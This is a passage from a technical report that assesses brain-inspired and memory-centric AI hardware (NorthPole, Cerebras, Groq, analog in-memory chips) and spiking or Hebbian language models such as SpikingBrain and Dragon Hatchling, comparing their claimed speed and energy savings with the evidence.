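A leading model would need an impractical number of chips. DeBole and colleagues calculate that gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters, would take 440 cards in two racks. At that density, Mistral Large 4 would need about 3,850 cards in 14 racks, compared with four B200 GPUs.

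### Why NorthPole doesn't train models

Training needs high-precision arithmetic, which NorthPole's designers left out to save energy and space, according to StatNano (2023). Precision matters because training changes each weight in tiny steps. A 4-bit weight has only 16 possible values, such as the whole numbers from −8 to 7. If a training step changes a weight of 3 by 0.01, rounding returns it to 3. A thousand such steps in the same direction would leave the weight at 3, although together they should change it by 10.

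Developers avoid this by keeping a high-precision copy of every weight during training. At the usual 16 bytes per parameter, training IBM's 3-billion-parameter model would take 48 gigabytes of memory, but the cores of the 16 chips that ran it hold 3 gigabytes in total.

IBM therefore relies on GPUs for training. DeBole and colleagues spent up to two weeks on eight H100s adapting an already trained 8-billion-parameter model to 4-bit weights. The adapted model averaged 56.8 on 19 benchmarks, compared with 56.4 for the original, so the lower precision did not reduce its average score.

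NorthPole remains a research prototype. IBM sells a different AI accelerator, Spyre, for its mainframes and servers (IBM, 2025). It has chosen Nvidia's B300 systems for a cluster in its cloud, under a $240 million agreement with Together AI, which runs open models for customers (IBM, 2026). Modha left IBM in July 2026 and has founded a start-up but hasn't announced what it will make.

### Cerebras, Groq and the speed of OpenAI's models

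Cerebras deals with SRAM's low capacity by turning nearly a whole silicon wafer into one chip, whereas chipmakers normally cut a wafer into many. The chip has 44 gigabytes of SRAM, about 230 times as much as NorthPole's cores hold. Er (2026), in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*, explains that the weights stay on the wafers and that a large model spreads its layers over several of them. The 4-bit version of Mistral Large 4 would need at least 14 wafers for its weights, plus room for users' caches.

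OpenAI has made the clearest commitment to these chips of any leading developer. In January 2026, it announced that it would add 750 megawatts of Cerebras capacity in stages through 2028 so that its models could respond faster (OpenAI, 2026). Neither company disclosed the price, but TechInformed cites press reports that put it at around $10 billion or more. A month later, OpenAI previewed a small coding model that runs on the chips and, the company claims, generates more than 1,000 tokens per second (Neowin, *OpenAI introduces GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark, an ultra-fast coding model powered by Cerebras*).

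In August OpenAI did the same with a much larger model. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) describes a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's most intelligent model, at up to 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times as fast as its standard service. Only selected customers had access at first, but the service shows that a developer can run a leading model from on-chip memory.

The chip itself probably accounts for only part of the 14-fold difference in speed. A provider decides how many users share each GPU, and adding users lowers the cost per token but slows everyone down. OpenAI's standard service is presumably set up for low cost. OpenAI also offers a Fast mode that runs the same model up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price. If Fast mode runs on GPUs, as seems likely, Cerebras is less than six times as fast as GPUs that OpenAI has set up for speed.

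Users also wait for steps other than token generation, such as running tools. Er reports that in a Cerebras test on GDP-Val, a benchmark of professional tasks, Ultrafast finished the work 5.6 times as fast as the standard service. If Ultrafast generated tokens 14 times as fast throughout, the standard service must have spent about 88% of its time generating them. The other 12% would limit the gain however fast the chip became. Er also reports that Ultrafast answered 2,500 exam questions seven times as fast as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. This is weaker evidence about the hardware, because the two models may write answers of different lengths.

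Cerebras has since introduced the CS-4, a system with three faster wafers. In *The Fastest AI Just Got Faster*, Cerebras claims that the CS-4 generates tokens up to 30 times as fast as GPU systems, with up to 10 times the throughput per watt of the CS-3. The energy comparison is with Cerebras's own older system, so it doesn't establish that the CS-4 uses less energy than a GPU.

Some buyers combine both kinds of chip. Lagonsin (2026), in *Gimlet & Cerebras to deliver AI inference at speed*, reports that the cloud company Gimlet plans 100 megawatts of Cerebras capacity. Gimlet's software sends each phase of a model's work to the chip that suits it best. This makes sense because fast memory helps much more with writing an answer than with reading a prompt.

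Groq's chip, the LPU, also keeps weights in SRAM but holds only about 230 megabytes, so a model with 70 billion parameters at 8 bits each needs more than 300 chips. Meta announced in April 2025 that outside developers could try its Llama models on Groq's and Cerebras's hardware. In December 2025 Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its founder, Jonathan Ross, evidently because it saw a use for such designs alongside its GPUs.

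SRAM chips also avoid the shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked DRAM in most AI accelerators. Patel and Singh cite an International Energy Agency forecast that the shortage will last at least until the end of 2027. A developer who can't get enough GPUs because of it could still add SRAM-based chips, as long as chipmakers have factory capacity for the extra silicon.

### Multiplying with electric currents

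In analog in-memory computing, the cell that stores a weight also does the multiplication, so the chip doesn't have to read the weight first, as even NorthPole's cores must. The cell is often a memristor, a component whose electrical resistance the chip can change and that keeps its new resistance without power.

The chip stores each weight as the conductance G (the inverse of resistance) of a memory cell and applies each input as a voltage V. By Ohm's law, the current through the cell is I = GV. All the cells that contribute to one output connect to the same wire, where their currents add by Kirchhoff's current law, so the total current in the wire is the weighted sum of the inputs.

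For two inputs and two outputs, the array needs four cells. With conductances in microsiemens and voltages in volts, the currents come out in microamperes:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 20 & 10 \\ 5 & 30 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 \\ 0.2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 \\ 6.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first wire collects 20 × 0.1 = 2 microamperes from one cell and 10 × 0.2 = 2 from the other, for a total of 4. The second collects 0.5 and 6, for a total of 6.5. Both results appear at the same time, and an array of 256 by 256 cells would do 65,536 multiplications in one step. Conductances can't be negative, so designers represent a negative weight with two cells and subtract one current from the other.

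The results are approximate, because engineers can't set conductances exactly and electrical noise disturbs every reading. If the first wire's cells end up at 21 and 10.5 microsiemens, its current is 4.2 instead of 4. Random errors partly cancel in a large array, but so do the positive and negative terms in a neural network's sums, often leaving a small result that even a modest error can exceed. Developers can reduce the effect of these errors by adding simulated noise during training, so that the network learns to tolerate it.

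Conductances also drift. In phase-change memory, one common kind of memristor, they fall roughly as

$$G(t) = G_0 \left(\frac{t}{t_0}\right)^{-\nu}$$

where G<sub>0</sub> is the conductance at time t<sub>0</sub> and ν is a small number that varies between cells. With ν = 0.05, a cell at 20 microsiemens one hour after programming is at 14.4 after 30 days. If every cell behaved this way, the chip could correct the outputs by multiplying them all by 1.39. But a cell with ν = 0.06 would have fallen to 13.5, so the weights also change relative to one another, and eventually the chip has to program them again.

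The rest of the system is digital, so the chip must convert signals on the way in and out. An array with n rows and n columns does n² multiplications but needs only n output conversions, so a larger array spreads the energy of each conversion over more multiplications. Suppose a conversion takes 5 picojoules. This adds 2.5 picojoules to each multiplication in the two-by-two array, far more than the 0.3 that a digital 16-bit multiplication and addition take. In a 256-by-256 array it adds only 0.02. However, a larger array also produces a wider range of currents, and the converter needs more bits to tell them apart. Each extra bit can multiply the energy of a conversion by two or more. Using fewer bits saves energy but reduces accuracy.

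Attention is also a problem, as it was for the ternary model, because an analog array would have to store new keys and values for every token. Writing to a memristor is slow and gradually wears it out, so designers usually run attention on digital circuits. Backpropagation would be harder still, because it changes all the weights in small, precise steps.

Patel and Singh consider processing in memory the most promising near-term response to the memory wall, and expect such chips to complement GPUs. They include digital circuits inside or near memory chips in this category, so their forecast isn't specifically about analog computing. Some designers are instead aiming at small devices, such as the European prototype for laptops and phones described in IO+'s *New chip brings powerful AI right to your device* (2026).

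### What two Chinese chips were faster at

In July 2026 the South China Morning Post reported on a chip that combines memory and computation in a single array (Chik 2026, *Chinese team’s brain-mimicking chip ‘up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU’*). The researchers, from Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, say their chip reconstructed the folded surface of a brain in less than half a second, 50 to 478 times as fast as systems with Nvidia's A100 GPU. They hope surgeons will use it for navigation during operations and doctors will use it to screen for Alzheimer's disease.

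This could be very useful in a hospital, but it is poor evidence about large AI models because the network fits on a single chip, which avoids the capacity problem that NorthPole and Cerebras face. The A100 also dates from 2020. The wide range suggests that the rival systems differed a lot in speed, so part of the 478-fold gap may come from their software.

The other claim is about training. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, relays results from the chip company Anatrix, whose AX100 chip solves matrix equations. The chip in the two-by-two example computes currents from known voltages. An equation solver does the reverse, so given currents of 4 and 6.5 microamperes, it finds voltages of 0.1 and 0.2. The AX100 represents the equation as a circuit and reads off the answer once the circuit has settled, which took less than 100 nanoseconds in a test.

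Anatrix says that in experiments with two AI models, its method cut the computing cost of updating the parameters by 92% and 56%. The cost therefore fell by factors of 12.5 and 2.3. Global Times doesn't name the models, give their sizes or specify the method used for comparison. The most likely use for a matrix solver is second-order training, which calculates each update as

$$\Delta w = -\eta\, H^{-1} g$$

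where g is the gradient and H describes how the gradient changes as the weights change. Finding H<sup>−1</sup>g means solving a matrix equation, which is expensive for a large network.

The widely used Adam method adjusts each weight separately, without solving such an equation. Its updates take perhaps a few dozen operations per parameter, while the forward and backward passes over a batch of a million tokens take 6 million. A 92% saving on those updates would therefore make almost no difference to the total. Efficient second-order updates could still speed up training if a model then needed fewer steps to reach the same loss. To show that, Anatrix would have to compare whole training runs on a large model.

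### Start-ups that promised the brain's efficiency

Rain AI, founded in 2017 as Rain Neuromorphics, set out to build analog chips from memristors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, invested in it personally, and in 2019 OpenAI signed a non-binding agreement to buy $51 million of its chips. Rain made an analog demonstration chip but later turned to digital computing in memory. By 2025 it had failed to complete a planned $150 million funding round, had not brought a chip to market, and was looking for a buyer. Rain's move away from analog computing is consistent with the problems with noise and conversion, but its failure to raise money doesn't prove that the technology couldn't work, because investors can abandon a company for many reasons.

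Unconventional AI is a much better-funded attempt. Naveen Rao, who had sold one AI company to Intel and another to Databricks, started it in 2025 and raised $475 million that December at a valuation of $4.5 billion. He wants to come close to the brain's energy efficiency with circuits whose physical behaviour does the computing. The company had no product when it raised the money, so the size of the round reflects investors' hopes and Rao's reputation more than the chip's prospects.

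### From faster answers to better models

Among these chips, only Cerebras's have clearly run a leading model. The largest model measured on NorthPole had 8 billion parameters, and both Chinese results come from narrow tasks. No test described here compares a chip's energy use or cost per token with that of a current GPU such as the B200. OpenAI's contract shows that it will pay for speed, but Cerebras may not make computation cheaper.

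OpenAI has presented its Cerebras capacity as a way to give users faster responses. Cerebras machines can also train models, as the sparse pretraining experiments showed, but leading developers would more plausibly use them to generate practice attempts for reinforcement learning. An attempt of 100,000 tokens takes about 31 minutes at the standard speed of GPT-5.6 Sol and just over 2 minutes at 750 tokens per second. The faster speed helps when a developer has to wait for the longest attempts before updating the model. A developer who can run other attempts in the meantime cares more about the cost per token, and would also have to load the new weights onto the wafers after each update.

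Faster answers could also help people build AI faster. Er quotes Jeffrey Wang, an OpenAI researcher, as saying that tasks that used to take a couple of minutes now finish before he can switch to something else. One user's comment in a vendor's announcement is weak evidence, and a researcher whose experiments take days on GPUs will still have to wait for them. But if faster coding agents did speed up AI research, the result would be better algorithms rather than more training compute.

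## SpikingBrain and other spiking language models

SpikingBrain is a family of language models that use spikes but run on ordinary GPUs, whereas NorthPole and the Cerebras wafers keep memory close to the processor but don't use spikes. SpikingBrain's developers, at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, hope that future neuromorphic chips will run such models on far less energy.

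In *SpikingBrain*, Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025) describe two version 1.0 models, with 7 and 76 billion parameters. They made both from Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B by replacing most of its attention with kinds that need less compute, then training the result on about 150 billion more tokens. They estimate that this is 2% of the tokens needed to train a comparable model from scratch. For the larger model, they also copied most feed-forward layers 16 times to create experts, and 12 billion of its parameters are active for each token.

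The team trained both models on hundreds of GPUs from MetaX, a Chinese chip company, in runs that stayed stable for weeks. This is evidence that Chinese developers can train sizeable models without Nvidia, but it has nothing to do with spikes. *SpikingBrain2.0* (Pan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes version 2.0, for which the team used Nvidia A100s. It also reports that the older 7-billion-parameter model scored about the same as Qwen2.5-3B, a model less than half its size, on a general knowledge test, and much lower on a coding test (40% against 74%).

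### From activations to spikes

SpikingBrain turns each activation into a whole number, then turns the number into spikes. A layer first sets a threshold V from the average size of its activations x, and divides each activation by V to get a spike count s:

$$V = \frac{1}{k}\,\text{mean}(|x|), \qquad s = \text{round}\!\left(\frac{x}{V}\right)$$

The developer chooses k. A larger k lowers the threshold, which gives more spikes and a more accurate result.

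For example, the activations 2.0, −0.2, 0.5 and −0.9 have an average size of 0.9. With k = 2 the threshold is 0.45, and the counts are 4, 0, 1 and −2. The simplest code would send a count of 4 as four separate spikes. SpikingBrain's most compact code writes the count in binary and sends one digit per time step, with negative spikes for negative numbers:

| Activation | Count | Step 1 (worth 1) | Step 2 (worth 2) | Step 3 (worth 4) |
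|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| −0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.9 | −2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

If the weights are 0.5, 1, −1 and 1, the three steps give −1, −1 and 0.5. The chip counts the first result once, the second twice and the third four times, which gives −1 − 2 + 2 = −1. It can process the spikes without multiplication because doubling a binary number only means shifting its digits. It then scales the total by the threshold to get −0.45. The exact answer is −0.6, and the difference comes from rounding.

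These spikes have little in common with those of the leaky neuron. Pan and colleagues removed the leak because it made training harder and less stable, and no neuron carries a value over from one token to the next. *SpikeMLLM* (Xu, Qin and colleagues, 2026), from the same institute, shows that such spikes give exactly the same layer output as ordinary rounded activations. The model is therefore a low-precision model whose multiplications a chip could do one binary digit at a time. On a GPU, the software multiplies by the whole numbers without creating any spikes.

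SpikingBrain 2.0 converts each activation into seven time steps, and 64.31% of the resulting digits are zero. The nonzero digits require an average of about 2.5 additions per weight. A chip can avoid reading a weight only if all seven digits are zero, so the share of weights it can skip must be smaller than 64%.

### Two kinds of sparse attention

Version 2.0 has 5 billion parameters and 36 layers, which use two main kinds of attention.

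Twenty-six layers use a sparse form of linear attention. Linear attention stores earlier tokens in a matrix M of fixed size. For each token t, the model adds the product of the token's key k and value v, an update of the same form as Hebb's rule, and then reads the matrix with the query q:

$$M_t = M_{t-1} + k_t^{\top} v_t, \qquad o_t = q_t M_t$$

Like the running summary in the Loihi 2 language model, the matrix never grows, so details become less distinct as more tokens share the same space. SpikingBrain2.0 therefore splits the memory into several matrices. For each token, a small router selects a few of them, as in a mixture-of-experts model, and the rest stay unchanged. These layers also attend directly to the last 128 tokens.

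Nine layers use an existing method called MoBA, which keeps every earlier token's key and value but uses only some of them. It groups the tokens into blocks, averages the keys in each block, and compares the current query with the averages. The model then applies ordinary attention to the best-matching blocks. During training on 512,000-token texts, the model selected 12 blocks of about 4,000 tokens each, or 9.4% of the text. DeepSeek's indexer selects individual tokens rather than blocks.

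Pan and colleagues decided where to use MoBA by replacing the attention in one layer at a time with linear attention and measuring how far the scores fell. They used MoBA in the layers where scores fell furthest, which were mostly early ones, and kept full attention in the last layer. After the same brief training, this arrangement scored 60.3 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 55.2 for evenly spaced MoBA layers.

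### What the model inherited

Pan and colleagues converted Qwen3-4B into the 5-billion-parameter model with 14 billion tokens of further training. Using their baseline for version 1.0, that is about 0.2% of the data needed to train a comparable model from scratch. The language model took 4,656 A100 hours, including later training on instructions and reasoning, and a version that also handles images took 1,977 hours.

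Most of the model's ability therefore came from Alibaba's training. The new attention mechanism at first ruined the model's predictions, but training it to imitate the original's outputs on 3 billion tokens restored 96% of its MMLU score. Abilities that depend on long reasoning recovered less fully in these results, which were measured after instruction training. The last row compares versions trained to reason.

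| Test | Qwen3-4B | SpikingBrain2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.5 | 69.1 |
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 89.2 | 81.0 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 81.0 | 68.8 |
| Writing code (HumanEval) | 86.6 | 71.3 |
| Competition problems (MATH) | 72.3 | 52.3 |
| Harder competition problems (AIME 2024) | 76.7 | 46.7 |

The developers blame the limited amount and quality of their training data, and they may be right, since further training had already raised the last score from 33.3. Spikes caused very little of the loss. On eight easier tests, changing the attention lowered the average score from 65.9 to 63.9, and rounding the activations and weights to 8 bits lowered it to 63.5.

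### Faster on long texts because of attention

The most striking result is the newer SpikingBrain model's speed on long prompts. Given 4 million tokens on 32 H100s, it produced its first token in 46 seconds, 10.13 times as fast as Qwen3-4B, which took nearly eight minutes. Both models ran in 16-bit precision, so spikes did not contribute to the speedup. It came from comparing each token with far fewer others, and was only 1.84-fold at 250,000 tokens. The same explanation applies to SpikingBrain 1.0, whose 7-billion-parameter model produced its first token more than 100 times as fast at 4 million tokens.

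Pan and colleagues also tested version 2.0 with vLLM on eight A100s. It produced its first token 4.5 times as fast as Qwen3-4B with 512,000 tokens of input and 2.6 times as fast with 2 million. It wrote the rest of the answer more slowly at 128,000 tokens (9.0 milliseconds per token against 6.3) and became slightly faster only at 512,000. Its main advantage there was memory, since it could handle 10 million tokens while Qwen3-4B ran out of memory at 4 million.

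The team built a separate version for GPUs that uses 8-bit floating-point numbers instead of spikes. It cut the wait for the first token by a further factor of 2.52 for inputs of 250,000 tokens, but only by 1.03 at 500,000 and 1.49 at 4 million. The paper's summary reports the 2.52 figure.

### Half the power, in simulation

One result depends on the spikes themselves. The researchers simulated two circuits in a 28-nanometre process, using inputs from a real network. One multiplies 8-bit numbers in the usual way, and the other adds weights as spikes arrive. At a clock speed of 500 megahertz, the spiking circuit drew 317 milliwatts, 46.5% less than the conventional circuit's 593. At 250 megahertz, it drew 161 milliwatts, 48.1% less than the conventional circuit's 310. It also took up 71% less silicon.

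The 8-bit baseline is much fairer than the 16-bit one used for version 1.0, when the team calculated a theoretical energy saving of more than 40 times. But the 8-bit comparison is of power, which is energy per second, and it doesn't establish how much work each circuit does in that second. The spiking circuit takes in the seven digits of an activation one after another. If the ordinary circuit has an array of the same size and handles a whole activation in one clock cycle, the spiking circuit draws about half the power for seven times as long, and so uses 3.7 times as much energy per result. The lower power is therefore not yet evidence of lower energy use. The simulation also leaves out the external memory that would hold a 5-billion-parameter model's weights.

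### Spikes from the start

Other researchers train spiking language models from scratch. This is difficult because a spike is either 0 or 1. A small change in a neuron's input usually leaves its output unchanged, so backpropagation finds a slope of zero and can't tell which way to adjust the weights. The common solution is to use a made-up slope in the backward pass. Liu (2026), in *SymbolicLight V1*, uses

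$$\text{slope} = \frac{1}{1 + (2a)^2}$$

where a is how far the neuron's internal value lies above or below the threshold. The slope is 1 at the threshold and 0.5 at a distance of 0.5, so neurons that nearly spiked learn more than those that were far from it.

SymbolicLight has 194 million parameters, about as many as SpikeGPT, and was trained on 3 billion tokens of Chinese and English. Its perplexity was 7.7% higher than that of a similarly sized GPT-2 model trained on the same data, and four training runs gave almost the same result. Keeping the gap this small required using ordinary numbers for attention and the connections between layers, with spikes feeding only some of the multiplications.

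On an RTX 2080 Ti, a gaming GPU from 2018, SymbolicLight generated 22.8 tokens per second and GPT-2 generated 91.5. By Liu's rough estimate, SymbolicLight used 2,848 millijoules per token and GPT-2 used 905. About 90% of the sampled outputs from SymbolicLight's spike encoder were zero, but the GPU multiplied by those zeros anyway. An event-driven chip could do better, so the test is weak evidence about the potential of spikes, but it does show that running such a model on today's hardware is slower and uses more energy.

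### Conversion at larger sizes

*Large Language Models Inference Engines based on Spiking Neural Networks* (Balaji, Madireddy and Balaprakash, 2025) converts existing GPT-2 models into spiking networks with a method called NeuTransformer. A neuron's spike rate over a window of time represents its activation in the original model. The method replaces the attention with a spiking version and retrains that part.

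The results got worse as the models got larger. At 117 million parameters, the spiking model produced the same character as the original 84.9% of the time. This fell to 75.4% at 345 million and 71.8% at 763 million, while perplexity rose from 27% above the original's to 43% above. Balaji and colleagues conclude that the loss in quality becomes unacceptable above 300 million parameters. They attribute it to errors in converting the feed-forward layers and to the limits of training with surrogate gradients.

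The paper's claim that spiking attention uses 65% to 85% less energy deserves little weight, because its own table shows the spiking version using more: 57 microjoules against 49 for the smallest model, and 514 against 382 for the largest, at 16-bit precision. The spiking models also drew more power in every measured test on chips from Graphcore, a British maker of AI accelerators.

This limit doesn't apply to all conversions. The ones that work on large models are those closest to ordinary rounding. Xu and colleagues converted Qwen2VL-72B, a text-and-image model, with an average loss of 1.19%. Their method, like SpikingBrain's, writes rounded activations in binary, so it can use the techniques that developers already use to make low-precision models. It needs three time steps for 4-bit activations, while sending one spike per unit of an activation's value would need 15.

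### A 6.4-fold saving on paper

Few spiking language models have run on neuromorphic chips, so researchers usually estimate the energy saving by counting operations. An ordinary network does one multiply-add per weight. A spiking network does one addition for each spike that reaches the weight, so the average number of additions is the number of time steps T times the firing rate r. With the usual energy costs of 4.6 picojoules per multiply-add and 0.9 per addition, the saving is

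$$\frac{E_{\text{ordinary}}}{E_{\text{spiking}}} = \frac{4.6}{T \times r \times 0.9}$$

With four time steps and a firing rate of 20%, each weight takes part in 0.8 additions on average, which use 0.72 picojoules. This cuts energy use by a factor of 6.4 (4.6 ÷ 0.72).

The estimated energy saving depends heavily on the inputs. *A Comprehensive Review of Spiking Neural Networks* (2023) mentions a more conservative estimate, in which a multiply-add uses as much energy as three additions rather than five, which reduces the saving to 3.75-fold. *Attacking the Spike* (2022) uses the standard energy figures and estimates savings of 1.8-fold to 12.6-fold for image networks. The lowest estimate is for a network that needed nearly three additions for every multiply-add it replaced.

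The figure of 4.6 picojoules is also for 32-bit numbers on an old 45-nanometre process, and few developers now run language models at 32 bits. *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives* (2024) argues that a fair comparison needs an equivalent non-spiking network that runs at low precision. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *STEP*, add that a chip can process the numbers in such a network one bit at a time and skip the zeros, just as it skips missing spikes. They work at the same institute as SpikingBrain's developers, but in a different laboratory.

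If the twin uses 4-bit activations and half the digits are 1, each weight takes part in two additions, which together use 1.8 picojoules. This reduces the spiking network's advantage from 6.4-fold to 2.5-fold.

Shen and colleagues also count the energy of storing results, at 3.12 picojoules per bit. An ordinary neuron stores its output once. A spiking neuron must update its internal value at every time step, and they assume 32 bits for that value. For one neuron with 512 inputs, their method gives these totals in picojoules:

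| Network | Arithmetic | Storing values | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 32-bit | 2,355 | 100 | 2,455 |
| Ordinary, 4-bit, half the digits 1 | 922 | 12 | 934 |
| Spiking, 4 steps, 20% firing rate | 369 | 399 | 768 |

The saving is now 3.2-fold against the 32-bit network and 1.2-fold against the 4-bit one. When Shen and colleagues applied their method to a whole image model with about 30 million parameters, the spiking version used 17.16 millijoules, slightly more than the low-precision model's 16.51 but much less than the 32-bit model's 43.16.

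Their method still leaves out reading the weights, which takes most of the energy when a large model writes an answer for one user. At the 5 picojoules per bit used earlier for DRAM, fetching a 4-bit weight takes 20 picojoules, far more than the additions in either network. So the spiking network could save energy mainly by not fetching weights for neurons that stay silent. If spikes are independent, 41% of neurons are silent in all four steps, and total energy use falls by a factor of about 1.7. Serving many users at once removes most of this advantage, because a weight that one user's token can skip will probably have to be fetched for another's.

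Two further studies support the critics. *Are SNNs Truly Energy-efficient?* (2023) found a large gap between the energy savings researchers had estimated and those in realistic hardware simulations. *Sustainable AI* (2025) found that well-optimised ordinary networks use less energy than spiking ones, except when the spiking network needs very few time steps and each connection carries far less than one spike on average.

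### The case for the defence

Researchers who favour spikes object that counting operations leaves out advantages as well as costs. *Attacking the Spike* calls its own estimates pessimistic because neuromorphic chips also save energy through their architecture, and it cites reports of 10- to 276-fold savings over CPUs and GPUs. These comparisons mix the effect of spikes with the effect of keeping memory close to the processor. They also depend heavily on the baseline and on whether anyone measured the full system, as the Loihi 2 language model shows.

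*Joint A-SNN* (2023) argues that moving data may take almost no energy on chips that compute inside memory. It estimates that on ordinary digital circuits, spikes need slightly more energy for data movement but less in total. *Sustainable AI* concedes that ordinary networks may compare favourably with spiking ones on hardware that suits both. These are good reasons to test each network on a chip designed for it, but they don't show what the results would be.

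More recent papers use low-precision baselines. *Spike-driven Large Language Model*, also from the Institute of Automation, claims up to 13 times less energy than a 4-bit model, partly because it clips activations so that more of them become zero. *Energy-Efficient and Dequantization-Free Q-LLMs* (2025) also counts data movement and reports up to 78.5% less energy than GPTQ, a common compression method, on a model with 2.7 billion parameters. But it assumes the chip reads weights from SRAM. At 4 bits each, this model's weights fill 1.35 gigabytes, about seven times what a NorthPole chip's cores hold. On most chips the weights would have to come from DRAM, where both methods use about the same energy per bit.

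Xu and colleagues designed an accelerator for their spiking models and report 25.8 times the power efficiency of a GPU running at 16-bit precision. That gain reflects lower precision and a specialised circuit as well as spikes, so the spikes could account for little of it.

### Large models without large spiking hardware

Models of up to 76 billion parameters keep most of their quality when they use spiking codes. The energy saving is unproven at that size, because the models ran on GPUs with their spikes represented as whole numbers. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that GPUs can't fully exploit spikes and that their approach needs asynchronous chips, which aren't widely available.

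Spikes have not reduced the compute needed for training. SpikingBrain's developers trained on GPUs with backpropagation and ignored the rounding when they computed weight updates. Converting a model takes little compute only because another company has already trained it. Sparse attention does reduce the compute needed to train on long texts, with or without spikes.

Version 2.0 uses the right kind of baseline, an 8-bit one, but that baseline is a circuit the researchers built for a simulation rather than a current accelerator. A more informative test would compare the energy per token of a spiking model on a finished chip with that of the same model in 4 or 8 bits on a recent GPU.

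No leading developer is known to use spikes in its main models, but techniques that contributed to SpikingBrain's measured speed are more widely used. Pan and colleagues note that several large commercial models have gone through conversions similar to SpikingBrain's to handle long texts more efficiently.

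## Dragon Hatchling: Hebbian memory in a language model

Dragon Hatchling (BDH) is a language model design that stores what it has read in the strengths of connections between neurons. Pathway, an AI company in Palo Alto, published it in September 2025. Unlike SpikingBrain's developers, who borrowed the brain's pulses, Pathway borrowed Hebb's rule for strengthening connections. Pathway runs BDH on Nvidia GPUs, so this kind of memory doesn't need a neuromorphic chip, even though Loihi 2 changes its weights in a similar way.

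### Permanent and temporary connections

*The Dragon Hatchling* (Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues, 2025) describes BDH as a graph of neurons joined by links. Some links have permanent weights, as in any neural network. Others have weights that start at zero for each new text and change as the model reads it. Researchers call these temporary weights "fast weights", an idea that goes back at least to Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut's work in 1987.

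Each neuron has two activity values, x and y, which are never negative. Every token passes through several layers (eight in most of the experiments), and each layer takes four steps:

1. Recall. Each active neuron sends its x through the temporary connections. If x is 2 and a connection has strength 0.5, the neuron at the other end receives 1.
2. Strengthen. The temporary connection between neurons i and j grows by y<sub>i</sub> × x<sub>j</sub>, where y<sub>i</sub> comes from the previous layer. If y<sub>i</sub> is 0.5 and x<sub>j</sub> is 2, it grows by 1.
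3. Compute y. The recalled signals pass through permanent connections, some excitatory and some inhibitory. Each neuron subtracts inhibition from excitation, turns a negative result into zero, and multiplies what is left by its own x.
4. Update x. The new y values pass through a second set of permanent connections, with the same subtraction and cut-off, and each neuron adds the result to its x.

The second step is Hebb's rule with a learning rate of 1. Earlier changes fade over time so that old text doesn't outweigh new text.

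About 5% of the neurons are active for a typical token, though the paper gives this figure for y in one passage and for x in another. If it holds for both, and the two are independent, about one pair of neurons in 400 changes its connection at each step. Nothing in the training pushed the network towards this sparsity. When Kosowski and colleagues showed a small model the same random eight-letter word eight times, 4% to 7.5% of the y values in one layer were active as it first processed the word, and about 2.5% during the repetitions.

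Some of the temporary connections are easy to interpret. In a model trained on European Parliament debates, one connection grew stronger whenever the text mentioned a currency, in English or in French. The researchers tested it on 50 sentences about currencies and 50 about other political topics. Across all possible pairs of one currency sentence and one other sentence, the connection was stronger for the currency sentence 95% of the time.

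### Backpropagation still trains the permanent weights

Pathway trains the permanent weights with ordinary backpropagation. Errors travel back through the layers and through the memory to earlier tokens, so the network learns what to store.

Kosowski and colleagues tried cutting the second route. The model could still produce some English, but it lost the ability to match concepts between languages. Its loss on English text in translation tasks was between 0.75 and 1.05, compared with about 0.65 for a normally trained model that ignores the source sentence and about 0.36 for one that uses it. Even this version used backpropagation through the layers, so Hebb's rule didn't replace it for any of the permanent weights.

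BDH also doesn't move anything from temporary memory into its permanent weights. Kosowski and colleagues think the brain must start doing this after the equivalent of 1,000 to 10,000 tokens, but they leave open how. A BDH model that reads a new textbook can use it while the temporary memory lasts, but reading it doesn't change the permanent weights.

The researchers did find another way to add skills. They took two small translation models, one tuned on French and the other on Portuguese, and placed their neurons side by side in a single network. Without further training, the combined model translated into English almost as well as the originals, but it mixed up the Romance languages when translating out of English. Developers would save a lot of training if this worked on large models, but the combined model had only 38 million parameters.

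### The same memory as linear attention

A full set of temporary connections would be too big, because with 32,768 neurons each layer would have about a billion pairs. The version for GPUs therefore compresses the y values into a vector v of 256 numbers before storing them, which reduces the memory to 8.4 million numbers per layer. If k is the vector of x values, the model adds k<sup>⊤</sup>v to the memory M at each token, apart from the fading. The entry of M in row i and column j grows by k<sub>i</sub> × v<sub>j</sub>, the product of the activities at its two ends, as in Hebb's rule. SpikingBrain 2.0's linear attention uses the same update. Many engineers who use linear attention to save memory on long texts have therefore been using Hebb's rule, whether or not they meant to imitate the brain.

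A memory with two rows and two columns shows how storing and recalling work. Suppose the model stores the value (3, 1) under the key (1, 0), and then the value (2, 4) under the key (0, 1):

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

To recall a value, the model multiplies a query by M. The query (1, 0) gives (3, 1) and the query (0, 1) gives (2, 4), which are the correct values.

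GPUs run this well because the updates combine. If the software stacks the keys of 1,000 tokens as the rows of a matrix K, and their values as the rows of V, the 1,000 updates add up to K<sup>⊤</sup>V, a single matrix multiplication. In training, the software also needs to know what each token would have recalled from the tokens before it. It can get this without building M at all:

$$q_t M_{t-1} = \sum_{s<t} (q_t \cdot k_s)\, v_s$$

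The right-hand side is ordinary attention without the softmax, and GPUs compute it for all tokens in parallel.

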